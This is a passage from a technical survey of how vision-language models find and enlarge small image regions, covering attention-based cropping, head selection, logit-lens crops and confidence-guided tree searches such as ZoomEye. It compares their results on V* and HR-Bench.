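Finding the target far more often doesn't always raise accuracy by much. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, hits rose from 22% to 90%, but the cleaned crop led to only three more right answers than the raw one. Zhang, Martin and colleagues attribute the small gains on V* to resolution. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 12.8 megapixels and V* photographs typically have 3.4, so the crop adds no new pixels. On HR-Bench 8K, where the first pass keeps about a third of the pixels, all three sizes of Qwen3-VL improved significantly. None did on V*, though it also has far fewer questions, which makes significance harder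 to reach. InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4-12B, which have smaller image budgets, gained about 7 points on average over V* and HR-Bench, compared with about 3 for Qwen3-VL.

Gemma-4 gained 5.8 to 11.0 points on V*, depending on model size, although the researchers had used 60 of the V* images to choose its layers. The re-look lowered accuracy in only one case, by half a point on MME-RealWorld-Lite with the smallest version, E2B.

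The results provide little evidence about whether entropy is a good trigger for adding the crop. In six of the ten models, the trigger fired on more than 90% of the questions in every benchmark, which is close to always adding the crop. The experiments didn't include a version that always adds the crop or one that adds it at a random step.

### Selecting attention heads

The sink study also found that heads which put most of their image attention on sinks give the target less attention than average, while other heads give it 10 to 30 times the average. Another way to clean the map is therefore to use only the heads that locate things well. Xie and colleagues' Head-Aware Visual Cropping does this in two stages.

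The first stage runs once per model. LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP reads the text in 1,000 synthetic images, and whenever it outputs a correct token, the method checks whether the image token each head attends to most lies on that piece of text. A match on a small area adds more to a head's score than a match on a large one. The method rescales the heads' average scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the heads that score above 0.5.

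The second stage happens for every question. It first discards heads with scattered attention, using a score called spatial entropy:

E = min(λ₁(C − 1) + λ₂ · D / D_max, 1)

Here C is the number of separate bright areas in the head's map, D is the average distance between their centers, D_max is the diagonal of the map, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. A map with a single bright area scores 0, and the method discards heads that score 0.3 or more. It then ranks the remaining heads by this score and by how much extra attention from the head would raise the probability of the model's preferred answer. It combines the maps of the eight best heads and chooses a box the way ViCrop does.

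On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 scored 46.36% without a crop, 47.87% with a map averaged over all heads, and 56.52% with only the heads from the first stage. Adding the second stage raised this to 57.60%. The reading test in the first stage therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but it closely resembles TextVQA, which asks about text.

ViCrop gets most of this gain without selecting heads, by averaging over all the heads of one layer. In the same paper, its best version came within 1.5 points of Head-Aware Visual Cropping. On V* with LLaVA-1.5, Head-Aware Visual Cropping scored 49.73%, which is about one more correct answer than the best version of ViCrop.

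The paper reports no gain on V* from any version of ViCrop with InstructBLIP, but the original paper by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues reports a gain from every version. The table converts both papers' scores into correct answers out of 191, using the scores without blocks for the original paper.

| InstructBLIP on V* | Original paper | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 68 | 72 |
| Relative attention | 74 | 71 |
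| Gradient-weighted attention | 81 | 66 |
| Pixel gradients | 81 | 67 |
| Head-Aware Visual Cropping | – | 71 |

The two baselines differ by only four questions, which explains little of the disagreement. Most of it comes from the runs with crops, where the results for the two gradient methods differ by 14 and 15 questions. Both baselines are also about what random guessing would achieve, and a guesser's score on this test typically varies by six or seven questions by chance. InstructBLIP's results on V* are therefore a poor basis for ranking cropping methods.

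### Adding evidence from the tokens themselves

A gradient-based map depends on the answer the model currently prefers, which may be wrong. *Seeing What Matters* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal that measures how unusual each visual token is. Patches of sky resemble one another, but a sign against the sky differs from them. The method, SLoFo, combines this uniqueness score with a gradient-based map of relevance to the question, crops the regions that stand out, and answers from the crop and the full image. Uniqueness alone can't distinguish the right sign from another conspicuous object, so the method still needs the gradients.

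SLoFo raised accuracy by 4.79 points on TextVQA, 2.58 on GQA and 4.60 on the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture. It also discards visual tokens during the second pass. The supplement to *Seeing What Matters* estimates that this pass takes 5.92 trillion multiply-add operations, compared with 8.15 trillion for ViCrop. The TextVQA gain isn't comparable with ViCrop's published 7.4 points, because SLoFo's second pass also receives a transcript of the text in the photograph.

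### Choosing how to cut the image into tiles

Models that split an image into tiles can cut a word in half, for instance "Breakdown" into "Break" and "down". Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, choose the tile grid to avoid this. Their rule doesn't select a region to enlarge. It tries several grids with different proportions and measures how concentrated the match between the question and the image is in each:

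pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ / τ), H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where sᵢ is the average dot product between visual token i and the tokens of the question, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The rule picks the grid with the lowest entropy H and adds its tiles to the model's usual ones. They call p an attention distribution, but it comes from the similarity of tokens at the first layer, not from attention weights.

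If one of four tokens matches the question well and p is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If a cut divides the match between two tokens, giving 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy rises to 1.19. Entropy also tends to grow with the number of tokens. The formula doesn't correct for this, so the rule may favor grids with fewer tiles.

With InternVL3-2B, the rule raised accuracy on TextVQA from 77.0% to 79.1% and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 64.3% to 65.1%. It added about 10% to the time per answer. Another method, which cuts the image at several scales regardless of the question, reached 78.8% on TextVQA but only 63.0% on RealWorldQA. Matching the grid to the question therefore helped little with reading text and more with general scenes. The complete ENCORE system also fine-tunes 0.14% of the model's parameters, which raises TextVQA accuracy to 79.8%.

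### Reading the visual tokens as words

*VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) chooses crops without using attention. It builds on the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to any token's hidden state to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. For a visual token, the most probable words often name what is in the token's part of the image.

The output layer is trained on hidden states from the end of the model and handles early ones poorly, so He and colleagues train a small network to convert early states into late ones, using the model's final-layer predictions as the target. This network has about 0.05% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model. VisLens is therefore not strictly training-free, although the model's weights don't change and the training needs no human labels.

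VisLens extracts the nouns that name objects from a question and looks for visual tokens whose most probable words match them. It groups neighboring matches, draws a box of at most about a fifth of the image for each object, and gives the model these crops along with the full image. In one example, when asked about the color of someone's pants, the model first denied that there was a person in the picture, although the most probable words for the visual tokens in the correct area were "pants", "shorts", "trousers" and "black".

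On V*, VisLens raised accuracy from 73.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, from 64.9% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 71.7% to 81.7% for InternVL3. The baseline for Qwen2.5-VL is about 14 points lower than in tests that give the same model a large image budget, so its gain might be smaller with such a budget. When SAM 3, a separate segmentation model, was used to find the objects instead, the gains fell to 1.0, 6.3 and 5.3 points, mainly because SAM 3 often failed to detect small targets.

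VisLens is fast because it needs no language-model layers to find the crop. The translator works almost as well on tokens straight from the connector. Thyme, in the table below, is a model trained to write code that crops images. ZoomEye is a training-free method that zooms repeatedly.

| Benchmark | VisLens, seconds per question | Thyme, seconds per question | Speedup over Thyme | Speedup over ZoomEye |
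|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 0.98 | 8.78 | 9.0× | 4.8× |
| HR-Bench 4K | 1.04 | 10.30 | 9.9× | 12.5× |
| HR-Bench 8K | 1.47 | 12.51 | 8.5× | 22.2× |

VisLens was about as accurate as Thyme on HR-Bench 8K and 2 points better on V*. The comparison with ZoomEye is less direct because He et al. ran it on LLaVA-OneVision instead of Qwen2.5-VL and extrapolated how long ZoomEye would need to match VisLens's accuracy.

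In a test on small objects in everyday photographs, only 39% of the crops contained the whole object, and the average crop covered 64% of the object. Some targets never appear among the decoded words. A broom, for example, was decoded as "branches", "leaves" and "shovel". The method also works poorly on text, charts and diagrams, because a single patch may hold only a letter or part of a line.

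## Tree search guided by the model's confidence

Cropping by attention works only if the image used in the first pass retains some trace of the target. A photograph in HR-Bench 8K measures about 7,400 by 5,400 pixels. When the photograph is shrunk to LLaVA-1.5's 336 by 336, a street sign of 60 by 60 pixels becomes about 3 by 4 pixels and covers a twentieth of one patch. An attention map made from such an image can mark a likely street corner, but it contains almost no information about the sign.

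Cutting this photograph into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and looking at each one would take about 370 views. A tree search needs fewer because it splits the image into quarters, picks the most promising one, splits that into quarters, and so on. Four splits narrow the search to 1/256 of the image, and if every choice is right, the model has looked at 16 views instead of 256. Choosing well is hardest near the top of the tree, where the model can't yet see the target and can only guess its location from the surroundings.

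### SEAL, a trained search system

Wu and Xie built the first well-known system of this kind, SEAL, in 2023. It uses two models, one to answer and one to search. They trained the answering model on 387,000 examples, partly so that it would list the objects it needed but couldn't see clearly. For each listed object, the search model outputs coordinates with a confidence score, along with a heatmap of where the object might be.

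If the confidence is too low, V*, the search algorithm that gave the benchmark its name, uses the heatmap. If the heatmap has no strong peak, the search model names the most likely location of the object, such as "on the table", and produces a heatmap for that location instead. The algorithm then splits the image into quarters, ranks them by the heatmap and repeats the process on each in turn. The answering model receives the crops the search finds, their coordinates and the original image.

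SEAL scored 75.39% on V*, compared with 45.02% for a similar model trained on the same data but without search. Replacing the search with either of two off-the-shelf object detectors gave about 62%. Guided by the heatmaps, the search took an average of 4.65 steps for targets it eventually found, compared with 6.62 for going through the quarters in a fixed order, level by level. Each target took 6.0 seconds on a data-center graphics processor.

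SEAL is less reliable at finding things its training didn't cover. It beats ViCrop on V* but falls far behind it on TextVQA. Wu and Xie note that the search often fails on items in diagrams because its training used common objects.

### Searching through captions

*Divide, Conquer and Combine* removed the need for training. Wang and colleagues recursively split the image into quarters until each piece fits the encoder's input size, and merge pieces that look alike to save time. The model writes a caption for each of the smallest pieces. It then captions each larger piece, using the captions of its parts as additional input, and lists the objects mentioned. The method keeps only objects that appear at two successive levels, since a piece cut from the middle of an object can lead the model to name something that isn't there.

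A text-retrieval model matches each question to the stored objects. The vision-language model describes the matching pieces, and these descriptions go into the prompt. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on V* from 46.2% to 57.3%. The gains on HR-Bench 8K were smaller, between 1.1 and 3.4 points for the four models in the main comparison.

Text can in principle supply the missing detail. When Wang and colleagues wrote rich descriptions of the HR-Bench images by hand, without giving away the answers, the models did about as well as when they received the key region itself. The model's own stored captions are less useful because it generates them before it receives the question. A caption may mention a street sign without the name on it, or leave out the sign altogether.

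### How ZoomEye works

ZoomEye, by Shen and colleagues, uses the question to guide its search and passes the image region itself to the model instead of a description. It treats the whole photograph as the root of a tree and splits each node into quarters, which become its children. A piece is split only if it exceeds the encoder's input size. With LLaVA-1.5, a V* photograph of 2246 by 1582 pixels needs three rounds of splitting, which gives 85 nodes including the root.

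The model first names the visual cues, the objects it needs to find to answer the question. A few worked examples in the prompt show it how. For "What is the color of the dog?" the cue is "dog". The search then relies on three yes-or-no questions about a view:

- Existing confidence: is the object in this view?
- Latent confidence: judging by common sense and the content of the view, could zooming in further reveal the object?
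- Answering confidence: does the view show enough to answer the question?

For each one, the method compares the model's probability of starting its reply with "Yes" to that of "No", and ignores every other word. If P is the probability of "Yes" after rescaling so that the two add up to 1, then

c = 2 · (P − 0.5)

The confidence score runs from −1 (certainly no) to 1 (certainly yes), and 0 means that yes and no are equally likely. The search stops when the answering confidence reaches a threshold of 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5 (a "Yes" probability of 0.9) or 0.6 for newer models.

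The search keeps a priority queue, a list of unvisited views sorted by how promising they are. At each step it takes the top view and checks the answering confidence. If the confidence is too low, it adds the view's four quarters to the queue and sorts again. Unvisited views stay in the queue, so the search can abandon a quarter that proves unpromising and go back to another.

A view's priority is a weighted sum of its existing and latent confidence, with weights that depend on depth:

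w(d) = (1 − b) · d² / D² + b

Here d is the view's depth, D is the depth of the tree, and b is 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for newer models. The weight w rises from b at the root to 1 at the smallest pieces.

The paper contradicts itself about which confidence gets this weight. According to the text, latent confidence should count more near the root, where the object is still too small to see, and existing confidence should count more further down. But the pseudocode multiplies latent confidence by w and existing confidence by 1 − w, which does the opposite. The appendix repeats the formula for w without resolving the conflict. The pseudocode probably has the two terms swapped, because it would rank the smallest pieces purely by whether further zooming might help, when no further zooming is possible.

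### A search with numbers

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 has to read the street sign in the V* photograph. At the root, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 when asked whether it can answer, so the answering confidence is 0.1. Because this is below the 0.8 threshold, the search splits the photograph. At depth 1 of a tree with three levels, w is 0.29. Following the text, this is the weight for existing confidence, and latent confidence gets the remaining 0.71.

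| Quarter | Existing confidence | Latent confidence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left, rooftops and sky | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.69 |
| Upper right, shop fronts | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Lower left, a pole on a corner | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Lower right, parked cars | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.44 |

The search visits the lower left quarter because it contains a pole on a corner, a likely place for a sign. The answering confidence there is −0.4, so the search splits the quarter into four pieces. The pole holds a traffic light, and the best of the new pieces has a priority of only −0.09. The upper right quarter, with a priority of 0.23, is now first in the queue.

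The answering confidence in the upper right quarter is 0.2, still too low. However, one piece of that quarter has an existing confidence of 0.9 and a latent confidence of 0.8. At depth 2 the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, so its priority is 0.86. The search visits this piece and stops because the answering confidence there is 0.92. The sign now measures about 36 by 51 pixels, up from 9 by 13 in the first pass, and covers 9 patches instead of 0.6.

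With the weights from the pseudocode, the upper right quarter would have had higher priority than the lower left (−0.03 against −0.12). The search would have gone there first, saving a step in this example.

This short search took 30 model calls. Of these, 28 were yes-or-no questions, four about answering and two about each of the 12 pieces the search added to the queue. The other two calls were for naming the cue and giving the final answer.

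If no view reaches the threshold after a number of steps equal to three times the depth of the tree, the threshold falls by 0.1 every two steps, and the best view so far can also qualify. For this photograph, the threshold would start to fall at step 9, and the search would end by about step 25 even if it had found nothing.

### Several objects

A question about the position of a dog relative to a cat has two cues, and ZoomEye runs a separate search for each. To decide when to stop searching for the dog, the model judges whether it could describe the dog's appearance, because a view of the dog alone would never be enough to answer the original question. For "How many dogs are there?", the search goes through the upper levels of the tree and keeps every view with an existing confidence of at least 0.8, rather than stopping at the first dog.

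ZoomEye then draws the smallest box that contains all the views it found. If the dog and the cat are in opposite corners, this box covers most of the photograph, so cropping to it barely enlarges them. LLaVA-1.5 would have to shrink such a box to 336 by 336 pixels, so when the box is longer than 1,000 pixels, ZoomEye instead pastes the separate views onto a blank image in the same arrangement. Newer models receive the full box and a small copy of the photograph with the box outlined in red.

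### Results

The table gives accuracy in percent, with HR-Bench 8K split into its two kinds of question.

| Model | V* | V*, ZoomEye | 8K, one object | 8K, one object, ZoomEye | 8K, several | 8K, several, ZoomEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.68 | 83.25 | 33.00 | 65.50 | 31.25 | 36.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.96 | 89.01 | 80.50 | 84.75 | 45.25 | 52.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.39 | 90.58 | 67.25 | 88.50 | 52.25 | 50.00 |
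| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.11 | 84.82 | 61.50 | 89.75 | 53.25 | 57.50 |

LLaVA-1.5 gained almost 35 points on V* with ZoomEye and 20 with ViCrop, which started from a lower baseline. The comparison isn't clean, because LLaVA-1.5 answers from the crop alone in ZoomEye but also sees the full image in ViCrop. Still, the answering model is the same, so much of the difference probably comes from ZoomEye's better crops. On photographs of this size, then, LLaVA-1.5 fails to locate many targets in its first pass that it can read once a search finds them.

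On HR-Bench 8K, three of the four models improved by 21 to 33 points on questions about one object. On questions about several objects, two of those three improved by less than 5 points, and LLaVA-OneVision got slightly worse. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained more on questions about several objects than on questions about one. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* has a similar weakness. As Wang and colleagues split images into smaller pieces, accuracy kept rising for single objects but declined slightly for several.

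The box around all the findings could explain part of this, since it grows with the distance between the objects. It is less of a problem on V*, where the photographs are smaller. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about relative position rose there from 56.57% to 82.89%.

Shen and colleagues also compared ZoomEye with SEAL. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, to match the resolution SEAL uses to answer. ZoomEye scored 81.58% on V* and SEAL scored 75.39%, although SEAL's search model processes each view at 768 pixels. General yes-or-no judgments from an ordinary model can therefore guide a search at least as well as a search model trained for the purpose.

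### Where the search fails

To see how much depends on finding the target, Shen and colleagues divided LLaVA-OneVision's V* results by whether the final box covered at least half of the target. Accuracy was 93.45% when it did and 54.55% when it didn't. This 39-point gap overstates what zooming contributes, because the targets that the search misses are probably also harder to recognize. The overall score of 90.58% implies that the search missed the target on roughly 7% of questions, so most errors occurred when the box covered the target.

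On the practical images in MME-RealWorld, ZoomEye's effect depended on the kind of question. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 23.42% to 52.53% on the motion of vehicles, and from 24.72% to 44.94% on the color of a person's clothing and similar attributes. It fell from 61.40% to 48.45% on the position of objects in remote-sensing images. In one such failure, the search found the right object, but the model couldn't locate the enlarged view in the full image. Accuracy on questions about which way something faces stayed at about 15%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of orientation, which zooming can't fix.

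The fixed grid can cut through an object, which causes errors. ZoomEye is also poorly suited to documents, because the meaning of a table or form depends on its layout.

### Accuracy against the number of steps

Lowering the stopping threshold makes the search end sooner. When Shen and colleagues varied the threshold for LLaVA-OneVision on V*, accuracy rose with the average number of steps and then leveled off. They compare this to how language models answer better when they reason for longer.

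They also tried splitting each view into 9 or 16 pieces instead of 4.

| Pieces per split | V* accuracy | HR-Bench 8K accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.58 | 69.25 | 8.20 |
| 9 | 93.19 | 67.63 | 5.71 |
| 16 | 92.15 | 69.75 | 5.02 |

Finer splits reduce the number of steps but not the total work, because the model has to evaluate every new piece twice. If every step but the last adds a full set of pieces to the queue, the averages are about 66, 90 and 134 yes-or-no questions. Splitting into four needs the fewest questions, even though it takes the most steps.

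### Starting from attention and correcting it

Two methods from 2026 try to reach the target with less work. *BVS* (Bayesian Visual Search; Li and Peng, 2026) starts from an attention map and corrects it using the model's judgments. It doesn't use a grid, so a view can have any position and a range of sizes.

The attention map comes from a technique called attention rollout, which follows attention back through several layers instead of reading it from one. It begins at the last layer with all the weight on the last token of the prompt and repeats

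r(l − 1) = ½ · (r(l) · A(l) + r(l))

where A(l) is the matrix of attention weights at layer l and r(l) is the importance of each token there. The added r(l) accounts for the information that each token carries forward unchanged. Li and Peng stop halfway down, because the map becomes blurred in the earlier layers.

The map provides a first estimate μ₀ of how relevant each possible view is. The model then looks at one view and gives it a relevance score between 0 and 1. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole surface from a few measurements, uses this score to revise the estimate for other views as well. After a single look at view z₁ with score y₁, the estimate for any view z is

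μ₁(z) = μ₀(z) + k(z, z₁) / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²) · (y₁ − μ₀(z₁))

where k measures how closely the relevance of two views should agree, and σ² allows for noise in the scores. Suppose attention rates two neighboring views at 0.7 and 0.6, and the model looks at the higher-rated one and scores it only 0.1. If k is 0.8 between the two views and 1 for a view with itself, and the noise is negligible, the neighbor's estimate falls by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.12. A view on the other side of the photograph, where k is close to 0, keeps its estimate. One look can thus rule out a whole area that attention had wrongly marked.

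The search next examines the view with the highest estimate plus uncertainty bonus. If the bonus equals the standard deviation, a view with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 goes ahead of one with an estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. By default, the search takes at most five looks.

To make the final image, the method deletes every row and column of pixels that contains nothing relevant. This brings two distant objects close together in the same order and avoids the oversized box that ZoomEye draws around them.

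Li and Peng ran ViCrop and ZoomEye on the same models. HR-8K stands for HR-Bench 8K.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B, V* | Qwen3-VL-8B, HR-8K | InternVL3.5-8B, V* | InternVL3.5-8B, HR-8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 82.7 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 57.0 |
| ViCrop | 84.8 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 69.2 |
| ZoomEye | 90.1 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 67.0 |
| Bayesian Visual Search | 93.2 | 79.5 | 91.6 | 74.6 |

On HR-Bench 8K, Bayesian Visual Search scored above 78% with fewer than 5 forward passes. ZoomEye and RAP, which retrieves image tiles by their similarity to the question, needed 20 to 35 and scored no higher. But the attention maps for Bayesian Visual Search come from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, which had processed the images in advance. Anyone using the method on new images would have to run that model too.

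The search's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the initial attention map, even though the search is meant to correct that map. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the rollout that stops halfway covered 92.9% of the target regions and led to 93.2% accuracy. Attention from a single middle layer covered 76.5% and led to 88.5%. A rollout through every layer covered only 12.0%, and accuracy fell to 82.2%, slightly below the score without any search. These differences suggest that a few looks cannot reliably repair a bad map. Li and Peng prove that, under certain assumptions, the average shortfall from the best view shrinks toward zero as the number of looks grows, but little follows from this about a search with only five looks.

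The other main addition is a version of k in which agreement between views falls off faster for small windows than for large ones, because shifting a small window slightly can lose the target. After five looks, this version gave 93.2%, versus 90.1% for a standard choice of k. By 50 looks, their scores differed by at most one question, so the benefit is mainly speed.

### Searching only when a detector fails

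*CVSearch* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by leaving the full search until last. The model first judges whether it can answer from the whole image, and does so if the probability of "Yes" exceeds 0.9, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.8 on ZoomEye's scale. Otherwise, the segmentation model SAM 3 looks for the objects named in the question. If it finds exactly as many as the question requires, the model answers from a crop around them.

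The search begins only if SAM 3 fails. It uses regions with similar visual features instead of quarters, so the borders tend to follow objects, and it discards uniform areas such as sky. It starts with the smallest regions and moves up to larger ones, the reverse of ZoomEye. If no region qualifies, SAM 3 tries again on the best large region.

Li and colleagues measured speed as questions per minute on one graphics processor, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy is in percent.

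| Method | V*, accuracy | V*, speed | HR-Bench 4K, accuracy | HR-Bench 4K, speed | HR-Bench 8K, accuracy | HR-Bench 8K, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 71.2 | 8.30 | 68.8 | 7.62 | 65.3 | 7.62 |
| SAM 3 only | 84.3 | 3.60 | 71.9 | 5.59 | 68.1 | 5.30 |
| ZoomEye | 85.3 | 0.68 | 72.5 | 1.29 | 69.8 | 0.68 |
| RAP | 84.8 | 0.66 | 74.8 | 1.22 | 76.0 | 0.58 |
| CVSearch | 90.1 | 1.02 | 76.6 | 3.77 | 75.6 | 1.92 |

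ZoomEye took about 88 seconds per question on V*, while CVSearch took 59 and the model on its own took 7. On HR-Bench 4K, CVSearch was almost three times as fast as ZoomEye. SAM 3 alone came within a point or two of ZoomEye's accuracy on all three benchmarks and ran four to eight times as fast, so for many of these questions a good external detector is a faster way to find the target than a search guided by the model's own confidence.

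The direction of the search accounts for most of the improvement over a conventional tree. With SAM 3 and a top-down search of a rigid grid, accuracy on HR-Bench 4K was 73.5%. Switching to regions that follow objects lowered it to 72.3%. Searching those regions from the bottom up then raised it to 76.8% and nearly doubled the speed. A plausible reason is that the most important choices in a top-down search depend on views where the target is still invisible. Starting at the bottom requires more views at first, but the target is visible in one of them.

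### What each signal needs from the model

An attention map covers the whole image after one or two passes, but computing it requires access to the model's internals and a good choice of layer, and attention sinks can spoil it. Confidence requires only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it works with fast attention code that never stores the attention weights, and with any online service that reports token probabilities. But each confidence judgment covers only one view, and a search needs dozens of them. This is largely why VisLens was so much faster than ZoomEye.

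Confidence also depends on abilities that attention doesn't require. The model has to name the right objects before the search begins, and its "Yes" has to be accurate. If it confidently claims to see a sign that isn't there, the search stops at the wrong place. The model's judgment of whether it can answer seems fairly reliable, at least on V*. At every threshold Li and colleagues tried for answering without a search, the model was right on more than 91.6% of the questions that passed.

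### Baselines differ between papers

Scores from different papers are risky to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. Without search, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 78.5% on V* in Li and Peng's tests and 89.5% in those by Li and colleagues, a difference of 21 questions out of 191. Image budgets, prompts and ways of scoring the answer can all cause such differences. ZoomEye raised the lower score by 9 points to 87.4%, still below the other paper's result without search. CVSearch raised the higher score by only 4 points to 93.7%, but that baseline left much less room for improvement.

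## When to crop, how a crop can mislead, and how trained zooming compares

ViCrop adds a crop to every question, including those the model can already answer from the full image. This takes time, and it sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked what is prohibited when driving on a street. From the full photograph, the model correctly answers "speeding". With an added crop of the road signs, which read "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answers "slow down".

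The crop shows a relevant part of the image, and the model reads the sign correctly. But the enlarged words lead it to answer with what the sign recommends, slowing down, when the question asks what is forbidden. Even an oracle crop can make an answer wrong, so better localization won't prevent every error of this kind. In another example, the model identifies the powder on a drink as cocoa with or without a crop, so the crop only wastes computation.

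### Cropping only when the model is unsure

LookWise is a training-free method that crops only when the model has low confidence in its first answer. The model answers from the full image, and the method averages the probabilities of the tokens in that answer:

C = (1/T) Σₜ P(yₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t. If C reaches a threshold τ, the method keeps the answer. Otherwise, it finds a region to crop and runs the model again with both images.

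Averaging token probabilities can hide a doubtful word. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, their average, C, is 0.78. LookWise would accept this answer on one benchmark, where its threshold is 0.734. The entropy trigger for re-looks, by contrast, checks each token separately.

LookWise justifies the rule by comparing questions where a crop raised the model's confidence with questions where it didn't. Confidence before cropping was higher in the second group, and the paper infers that models can signal when they need more detail. But confidence that starts near 100% has little room to rise, so some of this difference would appear even if crops changed confidence at random. A rise in confidence also doesn't mean that the answer became more accurate.

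The rule saves time on easy questions. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AOKVQA, it skipped the crop for 67.6% of questions and cut the total time from 26 minutes to less than 13. Accuracy rose to 73.10%, from 71.96% when every question got a crop. However, this result used the best of three thresholds that the team derived for AOKVQA. A fixed threshold of 0.92 gave 72.05%, practically the same as always cropping.

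The rule helps little on high-resolution photographs. On V*, it raised accuracy from 85.86% to 86.38%, or one more correct answer out of 191. Total time rose from 64 to 78 minutes even though the method skipped 22.5% of the crops, probably because selective cropping needs a first answer to every question and a method that always crops doesn't. On HR-Bench 8K, accuracy was 70.00% at every tested threshold from 0.94 to 1.00, and 68.25% at 0.80.

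### Finding the region by name

Most of LookWise's improvement comes from how it chooses the region. ViCrop uses attention from the position where the answer begins. LookWise first has the model list the physical objects in the question, such as "red sign" for a question about the animal on a red sign. It then gives the model the prompt "where is the red sign" and measures the attention from the object's name to the visual tokens.

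To turn this map into a box, LookWise slides windows over it as ViCrop does, but it also tries windows four and six times the base size. It picks the size with the highest value of

(largest sum − average sum of its neighbors) / area of the window

Dividing by the area favors small boxes. In the earlier example with 5 by 5 patches, where a sign covered four patches, this formula gives 2.5 for a single patch and 1.9 for the window that fits the sign exactly, so the crop would keep only a quarter of the sign. LookWise's smallest window is 224 pixels wide, so mainly objects larger than that risk being cut off.

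The table shows accuracy in percent. The LookWise team ran ViCrop itself.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, V* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, HR-Bench 8K | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, V* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 48.68 | 32.13 | 75.90 | 58.88 |
| ViCrop | 56.02 | 37.25 | 75.90 | 64.88 |
| LookWise | 62.80 | 42.00 | 86.38 | 70.00 |
| ZoomEye | 83.25 | 48.63 | 89.01 | 68.38 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on V*, using attention from the object's name scored 10 points higher than ViCrop, even when the method cropped every image. The advantage is less certain for LLaVA-1.5, because the original ViCrop paper reported 62.30% on V* for ViCrop with blocks, one fewer correct answer than LookWise.

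ZoomEye still scored higher on V*, by 20 points with LLaVA-1.5. This fits the limits of a single first pass at 336 by 336 pixels, which can't guide a crop to a target that is almost invisible at that resolution. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which receives far more pixels, LookWise came close to ZoomEye on V* and beat it on HR-Bench 8K in about a quarter of the time.

### Questions about several targets

ViCrop's single box is poorly suited to questions about relations between objects. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveScope*, trace part of the problem to the attention map. At the position where the answer begins, attention reflects the question as a whole and tends to concentrate on the most prominent object. In one example, Qwen3-VL has to compare the positions of a red backpack and a clock. Its attention goes to the red backpack, and when the researchers hide that region, it moves to a black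 backpack nearby instead of the clock.

They measured this on the V* questions about relative position, counting a target as found if a box covered more than half of it.

| Source of the boxes | Targets found | Boxes that hit a target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention where the answer begins, one box | 26.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, with a second box after hiding the first region | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| Attention from the name of each target | 64.8% | 57.0% |

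A single box that always covered one of two targets would find 50% of them. The actual figure is about 25%, so the method often misses both.

ActiveScope, the group's training-free method, looks for each target separately:

1. The model lists the objects it needs to know about.
2. For each object, the method averages the attention from the tokens of its name and converts the result to relative attention. Sliding windows then give a box.
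3. The model sees a crop of that box and answers whether the object is there.
4. If the answer is no, the method blocks attention from the object's name to the rejected region and tries again, up to three times in all on V* and twice on HR-Bench.
5. The method draws the smallest rectangle around all the confirmed boxes, crops it, and gives it to the model with the full image.

In step 4, the method blocks attention to the rejected region by setting its scores to minus infinity, which makes its weights exactly zero. Within one attention head, this only scales up the other weights and leaves their order unchanged, so by itself it would be like moving on to the region with the next-highest attention. But the block applies to every layer, so the name's tokens stop carrying information from the rejected region into later layers, which can change where they attend next. In one case, the model had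 mistaken a rock for a dog. The region with the next-highest attention was also wrong, but blocking the rock led the model to the dog. On V*, blocking gave three more correct answers than using the region with the next-highest attention.

The check in step 3 is fairly reliable. The model judged 95.8% of the crops correctly, though it accepted 10.7% of those that lacked the target.

With Qwen3-VL-4B, ActiveScope raised the number of correct answers on V* from 171 to 184 out of 191. Ten of the 13 extra correct answers came from questions about a single object, and only three from questions about relative position, where the model already scored 93%. On HR-Bench 8K, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 89.5% on questions about one object but only from 60.0% to 60.5% on questions about several.

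Locating several targets more accurately therefore helped little on the questions that depended on it most. One reason may be that step 5 combines the separate boxes into one rectangle, which has the same weakness as ZoomEye's box when the objects are far apart. The model may also have trouble comparing objects even when they are clearly visible.

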